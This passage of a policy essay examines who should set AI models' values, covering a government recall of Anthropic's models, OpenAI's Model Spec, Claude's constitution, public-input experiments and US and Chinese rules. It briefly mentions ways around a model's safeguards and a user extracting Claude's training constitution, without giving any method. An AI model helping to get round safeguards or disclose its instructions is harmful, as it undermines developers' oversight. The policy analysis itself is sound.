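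Accepting a government's answer means obeying it and contesting it only by open and lawful means. Anthropic met that condition by disabling the models within hours and publishing its objections. It would have failed if it had quietly kept access open for favoured foreign customers.

A company can ask for the government to have a power without approving of every use of it. Someone who campaigns for speed limits can still object to a fine on a road with no sign. Amodei had asked for a law that told developers in advance what would get a model blocked. The order came from executive officials, who have a weaker claim to a company's compliance than a legislature does, unless they are carrying out a law it passed. Congress had authorised export controls, but it had never decided how strong a chatbot's safeguards must be.

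A company can always find something wrong with the process. If it accepts only decisions made under a perfect statute, it will never have to accept one it opposes. Anthropic also objected to the threshold itself, since it thought that a narrow failure should not be enough to justify a recall. It may well be right, but it did not say what would be enough. It admitted that somebody would probably find a far broader way around its safeguards one day, without saying whether a recall would then be justified. An answer would have made its objection more convincing and given legislators something to use.

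The government can argue that officials who see an urgent danger may have to act before any law exists, just as a developer may have to set an interim limit. Officials should then meet similar standards by stating the limit, explaining it to legislators in private if publishing the reasons would help attackers, applying it to every developer whose model can do the same thing, and setting a date for the order to lapse. Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 could do what Fable had done, and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. Either Anthropic was wrong or the government treated two similar models differently, and without a stated limit outsiders could not tell which.

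Two days earlier, Anthropic had suggested court approval as one option for a blocking law, and it would have suited this case. The Commerce Department could have shown a judge its evidence in a closed emergency hearing, and Anthropic could have shown what GPT-5.5 did with the same task. The models might still have gone offline for a few days, but officials would have had to defend a particular standard to an independent judge.

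## Who chooses a model's values

The government's order kept Fable 5 offline for 18 days, and a developer can also hold back a model that might help somebody make a virus. But a developer cannot sell a chatbot without values and wait for a legislature to choose them, because even a refusal to answer a moral or political question reflects a view about it.

### One question and its possible answers

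Suppose users in Amsterdam and Kampala ask the same chatbot whether same-sex couples should have the right to marry. Dutch law has allowed same-sex marriage since 2001, and Uganda's constitution prohibits it. Neither user has said what kind of answer they want, so the developer has to choose how the model answers by default.

| Default | What the developer has assumed |
|---|---|
| Decline to answer | The question is too divisive to discuss |
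| Set out the main arguments without taking a side | Both sides deserve a hearing |
| Give the majority view in the user's country | The right answer depends on where the user lives |
| Give the majority view worldwide | Majorities can settle questions about rights |
| Say yes, because people have equal rights | The question has a right answer, and the developer knows it |

Setting out the arguments on each side seems the best default for most users, but somebody has to decide which questions to treat this way, and that is a moral choice. Most people would be appalled by a chatbot that gave a balanced account of whether women should vote, and some people feel the same way about marriage.

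In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), an invitation to researchers, OpenAI asked whether a model's answers about LGBTQ rights should change with the user's location. It also asked whether an AI should by default reflect the median person in the world, the user's country or the user's demographic group.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about who should decide

*How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) appeared less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when users were complaining about political bias. In it, OpenAI proposed letting each user customise the model's values "up to limits defined by society". It also wanted the public to share in many decisions about those limits and about the defaults. OpenAI wrote that making all of these decisions itself would break a promise in its charter to avoid an "undue concentration of power". It did not explain who would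 define the limits on society's behalf. Legislatures are the obvious candidates, but OpenAI discussed public consultation and outside audits instead.

That May, OpenAI wrote that individual countries should define what an AI may say, but also that "no single individual, company, or even country" should dictate how it treats disputed views. These statements are compatible if countries decide what is legal and someone else decides how the model behaves within the law. Dutch law permits all five answers about marriage, so a developer cannot use it to choose among them.

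In practice, OpenAI chooses. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 version of its model specification, gives each instruction one of five levels of authority:

1. Root rules, such as the ban on helping to create biological weapons, which nobody can override in a conversation.
2. System rules, which only OpenAI can set or change.
3. Instructions from businesses that build products on the model.
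4. Instructions from users.
5. Guidelines, which the model can drop when the context suggests it. A user who asks it to talk like a pirate has implicitly allowed it to swear.

Objectivity is a default that users can change, as thezvi noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the spec. A user can therefore ask ChatGPT for a speech in favour of same-sex marriage, but the model should not campaign unasked. OpenAI also allows itself to change a model's behaviour to comply with local law, and promises to be open about significant changes.

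OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company does not simply train its models to do what is best for humanity. Such a model would obey or disobey its users according to OpenAI's view of what is good, which would leave the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI also does not think that a more intelligent model could work out the right values, because people disagree about many of them. If a model were told only to be helpful and safe, it would decide for itself what to refuse, and people would have no written rule to dispute.

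This design reduces how much moral judgment OpenAI makes, but does not remove it. In one of the company's examples, the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without demanding an ethical justification from the user. That is a reasonable rule for a legal business, but an anti-smoking campaigner would not call it neutral. Any employee can propose changes to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text.

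Anthropic is more willing to give its model moral views. Its first constitution for Claude was a list of principles. The one it published in January 2026 is 84 pages long, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, and mostly explains the company's reasons. Anthropic calls it the "final authority" on how Claude should behave, and wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". It keeps fixed rules for a few extreme cases, such as bioweapons attacks, and otherwise relies on Claude's judgment. Relying on judgment may work better in situations nobody foresaw, but it makes Claude's answers harder to predict and so harder to contest in advance.

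On the marriage question, the two approaches produce much the same result, since Anthropic tells Claude not to volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. Anthropic consulted outside experts on the new constitution and asked earlier versions of Claude for comments, but it does not describe any public vote or survey. It had used a version of the document in training before publishing it. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce the text in late 2025, and Anthropic then confirmed it was real.

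Two months before Anthropic published Claude's constitution, Dario Amodei said on *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a handful of companies and people were making decisions about AI. According to Fortune (2025), the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." He offered this as a reason to regulate the technology, but he did not ask Congress to write Claude's constitution. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* discusses the remark alongside job losses, misuse and the lack of any law requiring safety tests.

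### Asking the public

Both companies have tried asking the public. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to train a model on rules that ordinary Americans had written. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

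The participants proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers, who had supplied 21 statements as examples, removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and demands that this kind of training could not meet, such as a rule that the AI should report crimes. That left 275 statements.

They chose among these using a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares. Suppose one group has 650 people and the other has 350. If 98 percent of the larger group and 70 percent of the smaller group support a statement, it scores 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.69. If 86 percent of each group support a second statement, it scores 0.74. The cutoff was about 0.72, so only the second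 statement would go into the constitution, even though the first has more supporters overall (882 against 860).

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The remaining dissenters do lose, but the multiplication gives the smaller group something close to a veto. The process therefore works best on questions that hardly divide people. A statement for or against same-sex marriage would probably fail, so the developer would still choose the default. The participants also did not say what a model should do when two of their principles conflict, and Huang and colleagues left that to the model.

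The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with the one Anthropic was using, but put more weight on objectivity and on meeting the needs of disabled people. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well at mathematics and language, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. It also declined more often to give political opinions. But when asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer. Changing the written principles therefore changed which questions a model treated as open and which it treated as settled.

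Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution for Claude. In March 2024 it added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights.

OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to experiment with ways of gathering public input on AI. A committee of its employees and outside experts chose the teams from nearly 1,000 applicants, and each team had to involve at least 500 participants. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that one team, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines on divisive subjects, including vaccines, with support from more than 72 percent of each group of Democrats, independents and Republicans. So people can sometimes agree on how a chatbot should handle divisive subjects. But many teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day, and some found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. OpenAI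 had said from the start that the results would not bind it, but it later set up a team to build public input into its models.

That work led to a 2025 survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English, about a third of them in the United States. They ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts that OpenAI had selected, without reading the Model Spec. A model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the people and the model agreed about 80 percent of the time. That figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's views. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so it might have agreed with people fairly often whatever the Model Spec contained.

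Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. LLMBase (2025), a secondary summary, reports that OpenAI clarified that its models may write political material for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted the models to write political material tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because this could enable large-scale manipulation. It put off a decision on erotica for adults. OpenAI did not show participants the final changes to check that it had understood their views.

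| | Who took part | What changed | Who had the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | A research model, then one principle for Claude | Anthropic |
| Democratic Inputs grants | At least 500 people for each of ten teams | OpenAI formed a new team | OpenAI |
| Collective alignment survey | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Some wording in the Model Spec | OpenAI |

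OpenAI may have been right about tailored propaganda, because someone ranking four answers to a single prompt is unlikely to think about the effect of a campaign that sends a million different messages. But a company that can set aside any result is taking useful advice rather than deferring. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was still investing in collective alignment, but it did not report a new survey.

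### The American order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, truthfulness, includes historical accuracy and stating when an answer is uncertain. The second, ideological neutrality, rules out manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

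The order responded to a real failure. Its main example was an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. But DEI is the only ideology the order names, and its list of objectionable concepts includes unconscious bias and systemic racism. Suppose an official asks a model whether American employers discriminate against black applicants. Researchers have often tested this by sending employers matching CVs under different names, and many of these experiments have found discrimination. A truthful answer would include those findings. A developer worried about losing a contract might train its model to answer more vaguely, and the order doesn't specify how vague an answer can be before it counts as untruthful.

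The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 that relied mainly on disclosure. Agencies must obtain documents about how a model works and what uses its developer allows, and must give staff a way to report biased answers. The guidance did not set a minimum score for models. The president named the category, and agencies rely largely on information from a model's developer to judge whether the model complies.

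Developers could comply without changing much. OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in 2024, already included the defaults "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In July 2025, OpenAI said it thought ChatGPT was consistent with the order. Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1.

That autumn, both companies published tests of political bias. The tests are useful, but each company designed its own. Anthropic gave models pairs of requests from opposite political sides and measured whether they helped both sides equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89. OpenAI used a different method and found signs of bias in fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's replies.

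The order covers only what the government buys, and any customer may specify what it wants. But the order could also affect the models the public uses, because a developer may find it cheaper to train one model for everybody than to make a separate version for officials. If so, a president could influence the answers the public gets from chatbots without asking Congress for a law, which the courts might well strike down under the First Amendment.

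### China's content requirements

Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have required services offered to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". These services may not produce content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

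A 2024 technical standard set numerical thresholds for these requirements. Developers must keep a bank of test questions that their models should refuse to answer, and the models must refuse at least 95 percent of those sampled. Developers must also keep a bank of questions that the models should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and culture. The models may refuse no more than 5 percent of those, so a developer can't satisfy the authorities by having its model avoid politics altogether. In a further test, at least 90 percent of the models' answers must be acceptable.

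China's requirements for AI models are more specific than any Western law on dangerous capabilities. The state names the categories, sets the pass marks and can keep a service off the market, though developers do much of the testing. The people who use the models benefit little from this precision, because Chinese citizens cannot vote out the officials who wrote the requirements, and the requirements restrict criticism that might lead to changes.

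Chinese developers have complied. DeepSeek's chatbot, for instance, avoids questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. CAISI's job includes promoting American AI, but other users had noticed the same tendency. Because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the American company Perplexity was able to retrain one of them to discuss subjects that China censors. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in China, so they have not had to decide whether to accept its rules.

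### Companies, the public, users or the state

Democracies usually settle disagreements by passing laws, but a government has a stake in how chatbots describe it. Officials gain little politically from putting a limit on help with pathogens in the wrong place, but they may gain a great deal from deciding what counts as a fair answer about the president. This danger exists in democracies too, so legislators have good reason not to regulate a model's opinions. They can still prohibit specific harms, such as defamation or help with a crime, and require developers to publish their specifications and any government requests to change a model's answers.

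Letting users choose avoids much of the problem, since the users in Amsterdam and Kampala could each ask for the kind of answer they want. But OpenAI warned in 2023 that too much customisation could produce chatbots that "mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". Many people also never change a setting. If 5 percent of a chatbot's 100 million users changed one, the other 95 million would still get the default. Users' choices also have to stay within limits that protect everyone else.

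Someone therefore has to choose the defaults, and for now only the company can. Publishing them lets people object, provided the model follows them. OpenAI and Anthropic both admit that their models sometimes do not. *SpecEval* (2025) proposes checking this by comparing a developer's specification with its model's answers and with the judgments of a model from the same developer. A company would find it awkward to dispute a violation that its own model had identified. But even a perfect audit would show only that the company had imposed the values it said it would.

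Public input can give outsiders some power over a model's values, and it suits defaults better than limits on weapons. A panel of ordinary people can judge whether an answer about marriage is fair without seeing secret test results, and the company can correct any mistake later. OpenAI called its grants "complements rather than substitutes" for regulation. Under that sensible division of labour, legislators would set the outer limits, a public panel would settle disputed defaults, and users could change those defaults for themselves.

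### Why companies rarely ask for a law on values

A company can consistently want rules on weapons but not on values. Limits on help with weapons need a common rule because attackers can switch to a rival's model. But if one developer's chatbot gives balanced answers about marriage and a rival's does not, the first developer's users still get balanced answers. Companies therefore do not need a law to bind their rivals on values, and a law that made every chatbot give the same answer would leave users with no different chatbot to switch to.

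Companies also have a commercial reason to keep control of their models' values. A model's character is part of what they sell, and a law on values would let officials redesign it. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) argues that the regulation Amodei wants is conveniently the kind that Anthropic can afford. A critic could add that the companies ask for rules that would restrain their competitors, but keep control where rules would mainly restrain themselves. Even if this were true, the good arguments against state control of opinions would still hold, but they are not reasons to give the companies the final say over a model's values.

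OpenAI wrote in 2025 that "no single person or institution" should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone, then put the public's suggestions through internal review. Amodei, whose company also had the final say over its constitution, said on a podcast in February 2026, as reported by Fortune, that he was uneasy about power gathering in a few companies "almost by accident". Both companies publish their choices and accept responsibility for them. But they also say they should not have this power alone, and they could give some of it away without waiting for a government.

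Facebook gave its Oversight Board binding power over individual posts, and an AI company could give a randomly chosen panel similar power over its chatbot's defaults. For a year, the panel could decide which political questions the chatbot treats as open and which as settled. The company might keep a veto for legal and safety reasons, as long as it publicly explained each use.
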